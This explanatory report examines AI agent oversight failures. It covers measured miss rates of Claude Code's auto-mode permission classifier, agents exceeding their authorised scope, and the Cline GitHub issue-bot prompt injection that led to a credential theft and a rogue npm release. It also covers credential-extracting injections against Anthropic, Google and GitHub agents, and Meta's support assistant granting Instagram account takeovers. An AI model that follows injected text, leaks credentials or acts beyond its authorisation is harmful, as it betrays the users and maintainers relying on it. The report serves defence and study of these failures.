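Anthropic supplemented the study with real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These were real projects, which answers the main objection to the study, but users had chosen their own mode and may have used each for different work. A model graded the harm, and the percentages apply only to flagged sessions.

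Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, finds the argument from fatigue convincing. But in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a post with the same title as Anthropic's announcement, he points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through, and asks for more independent confirmation of the company's claims about prompt injection.

### People who did better than 13.6%

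People supervise agents much better in some conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people without a software background as they supervised an agent through a simulated day of errands such as email and purchases. The agent took 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond its instructions. Some participants approved each action themselves, some left the decisions to a model, and some set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

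The participants who set rules did worst, blocking about 40% of the excessive actions. That was 20.1 percentage points less than the participants who approved each action and 14.5 points less than the model. These gaps imply rates of about 60% for approving each action and 54% for the model, a difference too small to show which was better.

These participants saw only 18 prompts, written in plain language about errands they could easily picture, while Anthropic's testers saw shell commands, sometimes more than 50. The number and wording of the prompts may therefore explain much of programmers' poor record as approvers. A company can change both without handing the decision to a model.

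### Independent tests on ambiguous tasks

Outside researchers have concentrated on requests that don't specify exactly what an agent may touch. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) reports that several agents given vague instructions for operations work crossed at least one boundary in between 55.8% and 67.8% of their runs.

In April 2026, Ji, Li and colleagues published the first independent test of auto mode, *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They wrote 128 deliberately ambiguous requests to cancel computing jobs, restart services, delete old files or remove branches, each with an answer key listing what the agent was allowed to change. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions that the key didn't allow. One reason was that 36.8% of actions that changed anything were edits to project files, which the classifier never reviews. When the usual command wasn't available, agents often got the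 same result by editing a file. The classifier also missed 70.3% of the unauthorised actions it did review, and it blocked 31.9% of the authorised ones. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference from Anthropic's 17% to the kind of task, and don't claim that the company's figure was wrong.

In November, *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) ran the same 128 tasks on newer versions of Claude Code and Codex, and on Alibaba's Qwen Code. It then resubmitted the recorded actions to the reviewers, adding a sentence to each request that stated which objects the agent could change.

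| Product | False approvals | False rejections | False approvals with the rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) | 8% |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) | 20% to 26% |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) | 20% |

On the original requests, none of the reviewers blocked unauthorised actions significantly more often than authorised ones. Codex's reviewer blocked 7% of unauthorised actions and 10% of authorised ones, so its refusals carried almost no information about whether an action was authorised. Verdicts also varied between runs. When Yang and colleagues ran the same classifier three times on Claude Code's 24 unauthorised actions, it missed 13, 10 and 16 of them.

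It's debatable whether these should all count as the reviewers' mistakes. Of the 143 unauthorised actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old files from a range of experiments, but the answer key allowed it to delete only the user's own files. No reviewer could have known that from the request. The user might have known, but a product that stops asking the user loses that knowledge. A reviewer could still have noticed that the request was unclear and sent the question back.

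Stating the rule sharply reduced false approvals, as the table shows, and cut false rejections to 2% or 3%. When the agents repeated all the tasks with the rules stated, they proposed no unauthorised actions in 384 runs. A stronger reviewing model didn't reliably help. OpenAI's more capable GPT-5.6 Sol approved 82 of Codex's 84 unauthorised actions, while the usual model approved 77.

Yang and colleagues took their rules from the answer key, however, so the rules were always complete and correct. Real users would have to write their own. Yan's participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which left most decisions for later, and many then approved the excessive actions when prompted.

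Codex's reviewer can approve an unauthorised action even when the rule against it is clear. In one rerun with the rules stated, it rated 76 of the 84 unauthorised actions as poorly authorised but approved 16 of them, nearly always because the damage looked small or reversible. OpenAI lets the reviewer approve low-risk actions without clear authorisation, and here it seems to have treated some medium-risk actions the same way.

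The experiment also shows how much more reviewers miss when they can't see command results. Using one procedure with nine models, Yang and colleagues found that reviewers missed 9% of unauthorised actions when they had the rules but not the results, and 2% when they had both. For cancelled jobs, where the command may contain only a number, the miss rate fell from 60% to 4%. None of the results contained hostile text, so the experiment measured the benefit of showing results to reviewers but not the risk.

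Ordinary software can supply some of the same facts more safely. Auto mode now checks whether a repository is public before the agent sends code to it, and looks for unsaved work before the agent runs a command that might discard it. The classifier gets these facts without reading everything the agent has read.

### Effects that a command doesn't show

A reviewer can also have a clear rule but not know what a command will do. Developers often use the command "make clean" to delete temporary files before rebuilding a program. What it deletes depends on a file in the project, so it can remove a few temporary files in one project and all the source code in another. Anthropic's classifier has that file's contents if the agent wrote it during the session, but has only the command if the file was already there.

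Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, tested several approval systems on 682 tasks in which the straightforward way to do the job caused harm. Harm occurred in 14.8% of tasks with auto mode and 19.7% without an approval system. On a second set of tasks, which hid the harm inside a tool that the user had asked the agent to run, the figures were 62.7% and 71.6%. These results reflect auto mode's design more than the product people use, because a Chinese model, GLM-5.3-Flash, acted as the agent and an OpenAI model served as the classifier. The runs without an approval system also used different agent software.

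Wu and colleagues' alternative runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace, records which files it changed and what it tried to send, and gives the reviewer a summary. The system keeps the changes if the reviewer approves and otherwise discards them. When they replaced auto mode's classifier with this system, using the same models, the share of tasks with harm fell from 14.8% to 10.0% on the first set and from 62.7% to 6.9% on the second. It also reduced needless refusals. A reviewer without the summary blocked 61.8% of harmless commands that looked identical to harmful ones, and in Wu and colleagues' own agent software the summary cut this to 1.0%.

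The method only works for effects that the system can undo. The system can restore a deleted file but can't recall an email, so the trial run has to be offline. Some programs will behave differently offline than in normal use.

This comparison didn't include Codex because its reviewer would have had few actions to review. Most of the harm took place inside the workspace, where Codex doesn't ask for approval. The sandbox keeps damage from spreading beyond it, but doesn't protect the user's project from the agent working on it.

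### What the companies promise

OpenAI says that Auto-review is "not a deterministic security guarantee" and should complement a well-designed sandbox and monitoring. Trębacz and colleagues add that it doesn't protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions, which could make a harmful request look innocent or do damage inside the sandbox. Anthropic writes that model-based defences will never be completely effective and can't be the only protection. Testers have misled both companies' reviewers into approving actions they should have refused.

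Both companies therefore keep some decisions away from the model. Anthropic's auto mode classifier is meant never to approve sending secrets or private code outside the organisation, even if the user asks. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists actions that Claude Code won't approve automatically in any mode, including recognised commands to delete critical folders. Customers also add their own restrictions. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes engineers at Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, who forbid the most dangerous commands. One of them switches back to manual approval whenever Claude's work will reach another team.

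Auto mode became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans on 14 August 2026, and recent versions of Claude Code start in it on every plan. Anthropic still recommends that people manually review Claude's actions for high-stakes changes to live systems. But users now have to switch to manual approval for that work, and those who had stopped reading the approval prompts are probably the most likely to forget.

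## Cline and other attacks on AI reviewers in build pipelines

A coding agent on a developer's computer takes most of its instructions from that developer. An AI reviewer attached to a public repository also reads text from strangers, and it often runs in the pipeline that builds and releases the software. A stranger who takes control of the reviewer gets its permissions and may be able to reach other parts of the pipeline.

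### Cline's unauthorised release

Cline is an open-source coding agent that had more than five million installations by early 2026. Anyone with a GitHub account can post an issue (a bug report or a request) on the project's page. In December 2025 the company behind Cline added a bot to sort these issues and write a first reply. The bot was Claude running in GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for automated jobs, and it had no permission to merge code or publish software.

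The security researcher Adnan Khan explains in *Clinejection* that an attacker could still use the bot to reach Cline's release system. The timeline combines Khan's account with Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) and uses Pacific time.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 December 2025 | Cline adds the bot |
| 1 January 2026 | Khan reports the flaw through GitHub's private channel and by email |
| 8 January to 7 February | Khan tries three more times and gets nothing back but a ticket number |
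| 31 January to 3 February | Cline's nightly release job fails in ways that suggest tampering |
| 9 February | Khan publishes the flaw, and Cline removes the bot within 30 minutes |
| 10 February | An anonymous sender tells Khan that they hold Cline credentials that still work |
| 11 February | Cline says it has replaced all its publishing credentials |
| 17 February, 3:26 a.m. | Somebody publishes version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program with a stolen token |
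| 17 February, 11:23 a.m. | Cline publishes a clean version, and seven minutes later marks 2.3.0 as one to avoid |

StepSecurity, a company that monitors npm (the registry where Cline publishes its command-line program), detected the suspicious release after 14 minutes, but the release remained the latest version for about eight hours. People and automated systems downloaded it roughly 4,000 times. A report collected in AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* gives the program's usual downloads as around 90,000 a week, or about 4,300 every eight hours. The bad release therefore seems to have spread at the ordinary rate, just by being the newest version.

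The unauthorized release, cline@2.3.0, contained Cline's normal program and an added instruction to install OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent that users hadn't asked for. OSV's *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026), a copy of Cline's security advisory, rates the severity as low. Henrik Plate of the security company Endor Labs agreed, telling The Hacker News that the release installed OpenClaw but didn't start its background service. The rating is fair for the damage done, but the damage was mild because of what the intruder chose to publish. The intruder could have used the same token to publish a program that stole passwords.

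### How a bot with no right to publish led to a release

Cline had kept the bot's GitHub permissions narrow. The bot could read the code and write on issues, which put it at the first level of authority. Its job received only one secret, the API key for Claude. But four other decisions connected the bot to the release system.

Cline had set the bot to respond to any GitHub user, and the bot's instructions to Claude included text the user had written. Anyone who could open an issue could therefore inject prompts.

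The bot could also run commands, an ability it hardly needed for sorting bug reports. Khan tested the flaw on a copy of the repository, and Claude carried out the planted instruction every time. If the bot had been able only to read files and label issues, the same deception would have produced some wrong labels.

The bot's job shared a cache with Cline's nightly release job, which published a test version of the software. A cache stores components that a job has downloaded, so later jobs don't have to download them again. On GitHub, a job can write to its repository's cache even if it doesn't use caching itself. The release job loaded components from this cache, so whoever controlled the bot could get their own code into the release job, which held the publishing tokens.

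Finally, the tokens used to publish the test version could also publish the main version. This was because two of the stores that carry Cline's editor extension tie a token to the publisher rather than to a single product, and Cline used one npm package for both versions.

Cline told Khan that its production releases had required a maintainer's approval, which "helped reduce exposure". But the requirement applied to the production release job, and a token can be used without running that job. StepSecurity found that version 2.3.0 came from a user account, not from Cline's automated pipeline. The intruder therefore didn't need a maintainer's approval.

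The intruder probably got the token through the bot. Khan calls the bot the most obvious route into the nightly job but couldn't confirm that anyone had used it, and the AI Incident Database's account includes the qualifier "reportedly". The four decisions would have been dangerous even if the intruder hadn't used the bot.

### The token that survived the clean-up

Cline reports that after 9 February it replaced its tokens for the two extension stores, but on npm somebody deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one active. Cline then checked npm's token page for the organisation, which showed no active tokens, but that page didn't list the exposed one. Trying the old token to confirm that npm refused it would have been a better check.

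Khan had passed on the anonymous warning a week before the release. Cline replied that it had revoked everything and had compared every release since 21 December with its source code, finding no unauthorised ones. The comparison could only show that nobody had used the stolen tokens yet. After the original report, Cline had taken 39 days to start a repair that took half an hour. It later told Khan, "You were right", and called its slow response unacceptable.

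The company removed its bots for reviewing issues and pull requests, and stopped using caches in jobs that hold release credentials. It said it was working on a safer design for any future bots and on answering security reports faster. According to its advisory, npm publishing now uses OIDC, which lets the release job prove its identity to npm and get a credential for that job, so the project doesn't need to store a long-lived token.

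This last change may be smaller than it sounds. StepSecurity reports that Cline's legitimate releases carried provenance attestations, which are signed records linking a package to the code and pipeline that produced it, while version 2.3.0 had none. That suggests Cline was already publishing in the safer way but had left the old token valid. Plate advises other projects to switch off old tokens as well as turn on the new method, and advises users to watch for attestations that disappear.

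### Agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub

Two months after the Cline release, the security engineer Aonan Guan showed that the problem extended beyond Cline's careless configuration. Guan, with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, used text in pull requests, issues and comments to take over agents from three companies and extract credentials. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that all three companies confirmed the findings.

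| Product | What it does | Bounty paid | Company's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review | Looks for vulnerabilities in pull requests | $100 | Rated the flaw critical and blocked one tool |
| Google's Gemini CLI Action | Handles issues and routine coding tasks | $1,337 | Added warnings to the model's instructions |
| GitHub's Copilot Agent | Works on issues that developers assign to it | $500 | Called the flaw a known architectural limitation |

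Each agent read text from strangers in the same environment that held its credentials, and had tools for acting on what it read. Anthropic's agent could leak its credentials by publishing them as a finding in its review. Copilot was somewhat better protected, since a developer had to assign it the issue first. But the attacker's instructions were in a part of the issue that GitHub doesn't display, so even a developer who read the page carefully would have missed them.

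Guan objects that neither Anthropic's fix nor Google's limited the agents' powers to what their jobs require. A security reviewer has to read code and report findings, so Anthropic could have started with no tools and added the few the job needs. Instead, it removed one tool. Guan believes the attack would still work with different wording, but bases this on the design and did not attempt a full bypass after the fix. GitHub's answer is brief but has some merit. If the limitation is architectural, a quick patch wouldn't remove it, and customers need to know that when they decide what to connect to the agent.

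The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* reports that none of the three companies published an advisory or requested a CVE, an entry in the public vulnerability catalogue that security scanners check. Scanners would therefore not warn customers who had set their pipelines to use an older version. Anthropic received Guan's report in October 2025, paid the bounty in November and revised the security advice in its documentation.

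In the companies' defence, CVEs were designed for faults in particular versions of a program, whereas every current language model is susceptible to prompt injection. The Next Web accepts that no established system exists for disclosing such flaws. This defence is weaker where a company changed a particular version, because it could then tell users which version to install. Cline set up its bot the month after Anthropic paid Guan. The bot used a different Anthropic product, so an advisory might have made no difference, but it would have described much the same mistake as Cline's.

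### Microsoft's analysis of Claude Code's GitHub Action

Claude Code's GitHub Action, which Cline had used, had its own flaw. Microsoft reported it to Anthropic on 29 April and published an analysis of it in June 2026.

Anthropic had foreseen the danger of letting strangers prompt Claude. When a project allowed this, the software ran Claude's commands in a sandbox with the secrets removed. But Claude's file-reading tool ran outside the sandbox and could still read the secrets. In Microsoft's laboratory test, an injected instruction led Claude to read and disclose its own Anthropic key, despite its training to withhold such keys. GitHub's scanner, which hides text it recognises as a credential, didn't catch the key.

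On 5 May, six days after the report, Anthropic released a fix that stops the tool from opening the sensitive files. This closes the route that Microsoft found. Like the earlier fix to the security reviewer, it blocks a list of known dangers, so it doesn't cover dangers missing from the list.

Microsoft began the research because it had seen prompt injection attempts in public repositories, against agents from several vendors. One attempt was in a copy of a large documentation project, where Microsoft thinks the attacker was testing methods before using them elsewhere. The project's bot could search the repository, read files and open a pull request. The attacker filed an issue that looked like an ordinary feature request, and in response the bot prepared a change that would have stolen login sessions from the site's visitors.

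That bot couldn't merge anything, so the harm depended on whether a maintainer or an automatic system accepted the change. A person reviewing the pull request still had a good chance of stopping it. In a pipeline where one agent writes a change and another approves it, the attacker only has to get past a second model, not a person. The change also comes from the project's own bot, so a rule that withholds automatic approval from unknown authors may not apply.

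### Losing control of a reviewer, or getting a bad approval from it

In all these cases the attackers wanted the reviewer's tools and credentials and didn't care about its verdict. A bot that wrote release notes would have served them equally well if it had the same access. An earlier case at CodeRabbit shows that such a takeover doesn't require prompt injection.

CodeRabbit sells an AI reviewer that customers connect to their repositories. In January 2025, researchers at Kudelski Security found that one of its tools, a conventional Ruby code checker, was running outside the company's sandbox. Kudelski Security's *How we exploited CodeRabbit* reports that this gave them write access to one million repositories, the number that CodeRabbit's website listed as under review. A single misplaced tool, rather than the language model, put all these customers at risk because they had granted permissions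 to the same supplier. Qodo, which makes a competing reviewer, has also responded to a researcher's report of flaws that included unauthorised write access to GitHub repositories.

CodeRabbit's *Our response to the January 2025 Kudelski Security vulnerability disclosure* (2025) says that the company disabled the tool within an hour, replaced the relevant credentials within three hours and moved the tool into the sandbox within twelve. The company has since added automatic checks that stop any service from deploying outside the sandbox. In the statement's subheading, CodeRabbit says that nobody accessed customer data, but in the text it says only that the investigation found no evidence of access, which is usually the most an investigation can establish. CodeRabbit made the statement in August, seven months after the repair.

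A reviewer can also approve something it should have refused while still under its owner's control. This happened in 2021 at Homebrew, a popular system for installing software on Macs. No language model was involved. Homebrew keeps a short file for each application it offers, and many pull requests only update the version number in one of these files. An automatic check approved such pull requests, and its approval triggered a second program that merged them.

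Homebrew's *Security Incident Disclosure* (2021) explains that the check relied on a component that could miss some changed lines. The check would then approve a pull request containing an attacker's code as though only the version number had changed. With Homebrew's permission, the researcher who found the flaw demonstrated it with a harmless change to one application, which the project then reversed. Neither program exceeded its permissions or leaked a credential. The failure was a two-stage rubber-stamp cascade, in which the merging program acted on an approval based on an incomplete reading and nobody else checked the change.

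Homebrew removed both programs, took away its bots' permission to change these files, and required a maintainer to review every such pull request. A language model would probably not have had the same fault, but language models have others. Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Adaptive Code Revision Attacks on AI Pull Request Reviewers* that current AI reviewers can approve code that is still vulnerable.

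The distinction matters when choosing a defence. A sandbox and a short-lived token would have helped Cline but not Homebrew, whose approving program was doing its normal job with its normal permissions. A reviewer that never misjudged code could still have leaked CodeRabbit's credentials. The Instagram account takeovers involving Meta's support assistant show that the question of what a system may do for a stranger also arises outside software development.

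### Defences, from strongest to weakest

The best defences against a takeover still work after an attacker has gained full control of the model. Removing permissions ranks first by that standard, because an attacker can't misuse a permission the reviewer lacks.

Khan advised Cline to leave its bot with only file reading and the few GitHub functions that sorting issues required. Microsoft recommends giving each token the minimum permissions for its job, using a separate key for each workflow, and watching for keys in unexpected use. It also endorses the Agents Rule of Two, which forbids any AI workflow from having all three of the following:

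- untrusted text to process
- access to secrets or sensitive systems
- the ability to change things or communicate with the outside world

Cline's bot broke this rule even if its Claude key is the only secret counted. A reviewer with write authority already has the first and third properties, so under this rule it must have no access to secrets. On a stricter reading, the shared code is itself a sensitive system, so no AI reviewer should be able to merge a stranger's pull request. Vercel and PyTorch come close to the stricter reading by reserving automatic approval for authors they trust.

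People grant AI reviewers too many permissions because restricting them makes the reviewers less useful. A reviewer that can't run code can't run the tests, so it may miss faults. Projects that want a reviewer to run tests safely can isolate the job that runs code from any job that holds secrets. For Cline, this would have meant a release job that loaded nothing the bot's job could have altered.

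Homebrew's current security guide describes a stricter pipeline than Cline's. Homebrew builds each package on a temporary machine that it then discards, so a compromised build can't affect the next one. Later stages reject any file that is missing or differs from what earlier stages recorded. Homebrew reuses some stored files, but only if the package's definition and relevant dependencies haven't changed.

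Isolation usually fails because something was left out of it. CodeRabbit had a sandbox but left one tool outside it, and Anthropic did the same with Claude's file reader. Both companies understood the risk and had protected the more obviously dangerous tools. CodeRabbit's automatic check on deployments is therefore probably more useful than the further staff training it promised, because the check would also catch the next tool that somebody forgets.

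Short-lived credentials limit the damage when isolation fails. Cline's npm token still worked eight days after the company thought it had revoked it. A credential that expired with the release job would have been useless by then. An expiring credential wouldn't have stopped an attacker who had code running inside the release job, since that code could have published a bad version while the credential was valid. But the attacker would have had to act during a release, and the bad version could have been traced to a particular pipeline run.

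A second check on the finished package can further limit what an attacker can do with a stolen credential. Homebrew records a checksum, a short string calculated from a file's contents, for each package it builds. Somebody who stole the credential for uploading packages could replace one, but users' computers wouldn't install it because its checksum wouldn't match. Changing the recorded checksum takes a pull request that a person reviews. This applies separation of duties to machines, since no single credential is enough to both replace a package and approve its new checksum. Cline's attestations could have served a similar purpose if npm or users' computers had required one before installing the release.

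Restricting the model to fixed outputs, as Vercel does with its two-label classifier, gives more uneven protection. A bot that sorts issues could choose from a list of labels, and ordinary software could apply the choice. An attacker would then have no free text in which to publish a stolen key. This works only if the model has no other tools, because an agent that can run commands may do damage before it answers. Fixed outputs are also less suitable for code review, because a reviewer that can't explain its objections in its own words is of little use to the author of a rejected change.

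Filtering the input is the weakest of these defences, because it depends on recognising an attack before the model reads it. Warnings in the model's instructions, such as those Google added, have a similar weakness, since the model has to follow them while an attacker is telling it not to. GitHub had added three further protections to Copilot, including a network firewall, and Guan bypassed all three. The Next Web cites an analysis of 78 studies in which attackers who adapted to the defences succeeded more than 85% of the time.

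Microsoft nonetheless advises projects to tell the model which text comes from strangers and to limit it to one stated task. This takes almost no effort, stops simple attacks and makes the agent more predictable. Microsoft presents it as an additional layer of defense, and a project that relies on it alone is roughly as vulnerable as Cline was.

Most of this ranking applies to takeovers. Short-lived credentials and fixed outputs don't prevent a bad approval. The remaining defenses are limiting which changes the reviewer may approve and requiring another check before an approved change reaches users.

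Homebrew recently took this approach when it allowed automatic approval again. It still generally requires a person to review and merge every change. The exception covers only lead maintainers' pull requests to the code of Homebrew's own program, and only after at least 48 hours without a human review. Copilot must have reviewed the change, the tests must pass, other maintainers must have been active recently, and it must be a weekday. Changes to sensitive files are excluded. Homebrew justifies the looser standard by pointing out that most users run the stable version, which doesn't include a change until a person publishes a release.

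## Meta's support assistant and the Instagram account takeovers

Account recovery is for people who can't log in, so any request might come from someone other than the account's owner. In 2026 Meta let AI-assisted software handle these requests for some Instagram users. Attackers used it to take over thousands of accounts in about six weeks, until Meta noticed and shut the tool down.

### What the assistant could do

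Meta previewed its AI support assistant in December 2025 and released it across Facebook and Instagram in March 2026. In the March announcement, Meta (2026) promised that the assistant would resolve account problems from start to finish and typically reply in under five seconds. It could explain a setting or a post's removal, and take actions such as resetting a password. Meta's product page also lists changing contact information and helping people regain access to an account.

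Meta introduced these powers in stages. Logged-in users of both apps could ask the assistant questions, but Meta planned to let it act on Facebook first and on Instagram later. For people who couldn't log in, Meta began with "select cases" in the United States and Canada. The attackers used a tool for this last group, called High Touch Support, which took requests from people locked out of Instagram. It had the fourth level of authority because it could have a password reset link sent to the requester without a person deciding whether the requester owned the account.

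Meta also said in March that people would keep a key role in the riskiest decisions, and gave appeals against disabled accounts as an example. It didn't mention account recovery, although giving an account to a thief can harm its owner more than disabling it does.

### From 17 April to 31 May

Meta said the takeovers began on 17 April, according to the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026). Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026) cites a report that Telegram users had been discussing the flaw since March.

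KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reports that instructions for the takeovers spread across several Telegram channels on Sunday 31 May. That weekend, attackers posted pro-Iranian messages from the Obama White House's account, unused since 2017, and from the account of John Bentivegna, chief master sergeant of the US Space Force. Other victims included the beauty retailer Sephora, the home security company SimpliSafe and Jane Wong, a security researcher who used to work at Meta. Some attackers wanted short usernames, which collectors buy. The group behind one Telegram video said the names it had taken were worth more than half a million dollars.

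Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, says that the company found the flaw on 31 May, switched the tool off the same day and cancelled every reset link the tool had issued through the faulty route. The news site 404 Media first reported the story on 1 June, and Meta said the problem was fixed. But The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta's AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* (2026) reports that more users said they had lost access on 2 June, and that Telegram users claimed the method still worked.

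Those reports don't necessarily contradict Meta. The company had put every potentially affected account behind a mandatory security check, which an owner could easily mistake for a takeover. Some people also probably discovered an earlier theft only when they next opened the app.

### Which accounts the figures count

| Accounts | What the figure counts | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| About 34,000 | "Affected" accounts, with no published definition | Internal Meta documents |
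| 20,225 | Accounts that had a password reset through the tool and no two-factor authentication, and that a stranger probably entered | Meta's filing in Maine |
| Over 3,500 | Accounts whose username attackers took and changed | Internal Meta documents |

The two larger figures are compatible. Isaac and Tan (2026) saw the internal documents and write in their New York Times report, *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked*, that 20,000 of the 34,000 accounts were breached, so the filing appears to count a subset of the 34,000.

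The other 14,000 or so probably include accounts protected by two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, such as a code sent to the owner's phone. Attackers could reset the passwords on these accounts but couldn't get in, and Meta's definition of the 20,225 excludes them. The headline of Android Authority's *Hackers used Meta AI to expose over 34,000 Instagram accounts* (2026) uses the larger figure, but the body links the exposure of personal information to the roughly 20,000 compromised accounts.

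Meta calls its count of hacked accounts an upper bound. SecurityWeek's *Meta Says 20,000 Instagram Accounts Hacked via AI Tool Abuse* explains that genuine owners may have requested some of the resets and then logged in, as the tool was meant to allow. Meta also says it doesn't know what information, if any, the intruders viewed. They could have read private messages, contact details and dates of birth.

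The 20,225 figure is probably worldwide, though the filing doesn't specify whether everyone counted was in the United States. Meta counted 30 people in Maine and 37 in Nebraska, which together have about 1% of the US population. If other states were similar, there would have been about 6,700 cases nationwide, a third of the total. This estimate is rough because owners of valuable accounts may be concentrated in places like Los Angeles and New York.

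### Whether the model or the software failed

The system let a requester supply a new email address and receive a reset link there. Opening that link proved that the requester controlled the new mailbox, but not that they owned the Instagram account. The system also used the request's apparent location, but a requester can fake a location, and many strangers live near any given account owner.

Meta's letter says the AI tool "functioned as intended" and that a bug in a separate code path stopped the system from checking the supplied address against the one on the account. Without the bug, the system would have rejected the request. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesperson, told Isaac and Tan that back-end checks had failed and that the AI agent wasn't the cause.

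Reuters' *High-profile Meta AI chatbot breach spotlights security risks of automation* (2026) says that attackers persuaded the chatbot, and classes this as prompt injection. Willison (2026) had written two days earlier that the attack hardly qualified as prompt injection, because the bot could skip the whole recovery process for anyone who asked. Willison has the better argument, since prompt injection involves a model mistaking data for an instruction, and a recovery request is supposed to be an instruction. According to 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, the attackers needed only a plain request, which also suggests that the model had no rule against granting it.

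Meta's explanation is therefore plausible, though the company hasn't published the code or the conversations that would confirm it. Meta also had a commercial reason to clear the AI of blame, since it had just begun offering customer service agents to businesses.

The explanation doesn't excuse the design. If Meta never expected the model to judge who owned an account, only one check, in another part of the system, protected accounts without two-factor authentication, and nobody noticed for six weeks that it didn't work. Brian Westnedge of the security company Red Sift told Reuters that Meta had given the model "privileged actions without privileged access controls". His criticism applies whether the control was missing from the design or broken by a bug.

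### Why the check belongs outside the model

Even if the model's judgment had been at fault, better training or stricter instructions might not have stopped every false claim. If the model had learned to refuse 99% of them, it would still have granted 200 out of 20,000, and the people it refused could have tried again.

A fixed check doesn't have this weakness. Ordinary software looks up the address on the account and sends the link only to that address, so the link goes to the owner even if a thief tricks the model. Meta says it will repair this check before it relaunches the tool.

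The takeovers offer some evidence that such checks work. KrebsOnSecurity reports that, according to the attackers, the method failed against every account with two-factor authentication. The recovery tool made the same mistake with those accounts, but it could not waive the second proof of identity at login. Even a code sent by text message, the weakest form that Instagram offers, would probably have stopped the attackers.

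Meta's bug affected one route to a password reset, and the company is now reviewing similar routes across its platforms. Programmers can avoid searching for every route by putting the check in the code that changes the password, so that every request must pass it. An AI assistant added later would then be subject to the same check, even if its developers didn't know the check existed.

Requiring a strict match with the address on file locks out people who have lost their old mailbox, and if a thief has already changed the address, it sends the link to the thief. The owners in these cases need recovery most, and some presumably turned to the assistant because the usual reset had failed. For them, the system could demand other evidence of ownership, warn all the account's previous addresses and wait several days before changing anything, or pass the case to a trained person. Each option would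 make recovery slower for honest owners, and Meta built the assistant to fix slow recovery.

### How deceived support staff compare

People make the same mistake. In a 2025 lawsuit, the cleaning products company Clorox alleged that help desk staff at its contractor Cognizant gave a caller new passwords in 2023 without the identity check that Clorox's procedures required. Cognizant says it did its limited job reasonably. Ian Goldin, a researcher at the network company Lumen, told KrebsOnSecurity that chatbots are as eager to help as human support staff and as easy to trick.

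Automation let the mistake spread further. The 20,225 resets average about 460 a day over 44 days. If a human agent took ten minutes over each, Meta would have needed nearly ten people working full time on recoveries for thieves, all falling for the same story day after day. Paganini (2026), in *Instagram Account Hijacks Expose the Security Risks of AI-Powered Support*, points out that an AI system can repeat a mistake thousands of times without becoming suspicious or asking a supervisor for help. An attacker dealing with human staff has to find someone careless, and may get a different answer from the next person. Flawed software gives everyone the same answer, so a single video was enough to teach strangers the method.

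Human staff wouldn't necessarily have detected the thefts sooner, since tired agents with a long queue can miss a pattern, especially when each sees only part of it. But Meta's software should have been good at spotting this pattern. In March, the company had said its AI stopped a takeover by noticing a login from a new location, a changed password and edits to the profile. Many of the stolen accounts had a new password and a new username, yet Meta found the flaw only on the day instructions for using it spread publicly. The company hasn't explained why its detection didn't work. The thieves may have hidden one of the three signs by faking their locations.

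Once somebody finds the problem, it is easier to deal with in software than among staff. Meta could close the route for everyone and cancel the outstanding links within a day, and it had a count of likely victims by 5 June. A company whose staff had been deceived would have to retrain them and search their case notes, and it would be less sure of finding every victim.

The human service that preceded the assistant was not good either. Victims told 404 Media that they had no way to reach a person, which is also a common complaint about wrongful bans. Wong, who had worked at Meta, got back in within about ten minutes. The *Class Action Complaint* (2024) in an earlier case against Meta alleges that layoffs in late 2022 and early 2023 destroyed the company's customer support and left hacked users without help. It cites a letter in which state attorneys general reported that complaints about account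 takeovers had risen by between 270% and 740% in a year.

### Meta keeps its AI support running

According to its internal documents, Meta decided to "leave all products on" and pause a single experiment, a chat for people who had forgotten their Instagram password. This is consistent with the company's statement to the states that it had disabled the recovery tool, if that tool was the experiment, as it seems to have been. The wider support assistant stayed available.

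Meta also said that its AI agents had helped 30% more people in the United States and Canada recover hacked accounts in 2025. If that is right, withdrawing the agents would make recovery harder for many owners. But the figure doesn't show how many accounts went to the wrong person, and a system that sent a reset link to anyone who asked would also increase recoveries. The figure also predates the March release.

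Meta's listing in Maine gives 19 June as the date for notifying victims, almost three weeks after the discovery. However, *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (this week in security, 2026) reports that Instagram had already begun sending victims password reset notices. Meta didn't offer them identity theft protection. The OECD added the case to its AI incident monitor, which has no enforcement powers.

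No regulator, legislature or court appears to have taken public action over the takeovers since Meta notified the states. The 2024 lawsuit alleges the opposite failure, that Meta did nothing when owners asked for their accounts back.

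## Removals and account bans at Meta and YouTube

People also lose their accounts when a platform closes them, sometimes mistakenly, for breaking its rules. Platforms removed posts and accounts automatically long before they had large language models, and two older cases, at Facebook in 2022 and YouTube in 2020, include figures on appeals.

### The Colombian police cartoon

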